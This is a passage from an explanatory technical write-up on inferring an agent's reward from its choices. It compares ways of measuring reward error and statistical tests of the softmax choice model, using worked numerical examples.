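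This sounds like a contradiction of Hong and colleagues, but part of the disagreement is over how to measure error. Skalse and Abate object that ordinary distance can be large between rewards that rank policies identically and tiny between rewards that rank them in opposite orders. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best-fitting reward and for not showing when the curvature assumption should hold. Two of the examples above show how much the choice of distance matters:

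| Example | Ordinary distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent random slips, values 4, 0, -4 | 1.9 | 0.11 |
| Bicycle listed twice, true advantage 0.3 | 0.57 | 1 |

The slips distort the size of the gaps but keep the order of the actions. The duplicate causes a smaller numerical error, but the inferred reward ranks all policies in reverse order. The duplicate therefore matters more for advising the agent, while the slips matter more for estimating how bad the worst action is.

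### Tests of fit

Choice data from a single environment can't refute the softmax assumption if every state and action has its own free reward, because the formula of Cao and colleagues then gives rewards that reproduce any policy that takes every action with positive probability. The softmax model fits both the duplicated bicycle and the random slips perfectly. Testing the assumption requires some restriction that the data could violate.

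Shared features provide a way to test the softmax model. In the earlier example with true values of 1, 0.5 and -1, a model with evenly spaced values predicts shares of 0.614, 0.269 and 0.118, while the agent's actual probabilities are 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078. After 1,000 choices, Pearson's chi-squared statistic would be about 40, well above the 5 percent cut-off of 3.84. For the sample of 650, 255 and 95, where the true values are evenly spaced, the statistic is 0.10. If there are many states that the agent seldom visits, the counts are too small for this test, but the observer can check whether a flexible classifier predicts held-out choices better than the softmax model does.

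Changing the available options tests Luce's axiom directly. If the observer removes one of the two bicycles, a softmax agent would keep choosing the pony over the remaining bicycle by 2 to 1, but the agent in the example switches to even odds. With 500 choices from each set of options, the log odds differ by 0.69 with a standard error of 0.14, so the test would almost certainly detect the duplicate.

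Observing the agent in two environments also gives predictions to check, if its rewards and temperature stay the same. The two policies supply $2|S|(|A|-1)$ independent probabilities. When the environments differ enough for the method of Cao and colleagues to work, these probabilities depend on only $|S||A|-1$ unknown reward differences. That leaves $|S|(|A|-2)+1$ predictions, or three for two states and three actions. If a prediction fails, the choice model, the discount factor or the transition probabilities could be wrong.

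If a test fails, the observer can't simply learn the right model from the same data. Skalse and Abate cite Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who showed that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both the reward and the choice model from one data set. Hong and colleagues cite Shah and others (2019), who tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks and found it difficult without prior knowledge.

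Outside knowledge about even a few rewards helps with both problems. An observer who knows that the agent values the bicycle and the pony equally would expect an estimated gap near zero, but after 1,000 choices would find a gap of 0.69 with a standard error of 0.08.
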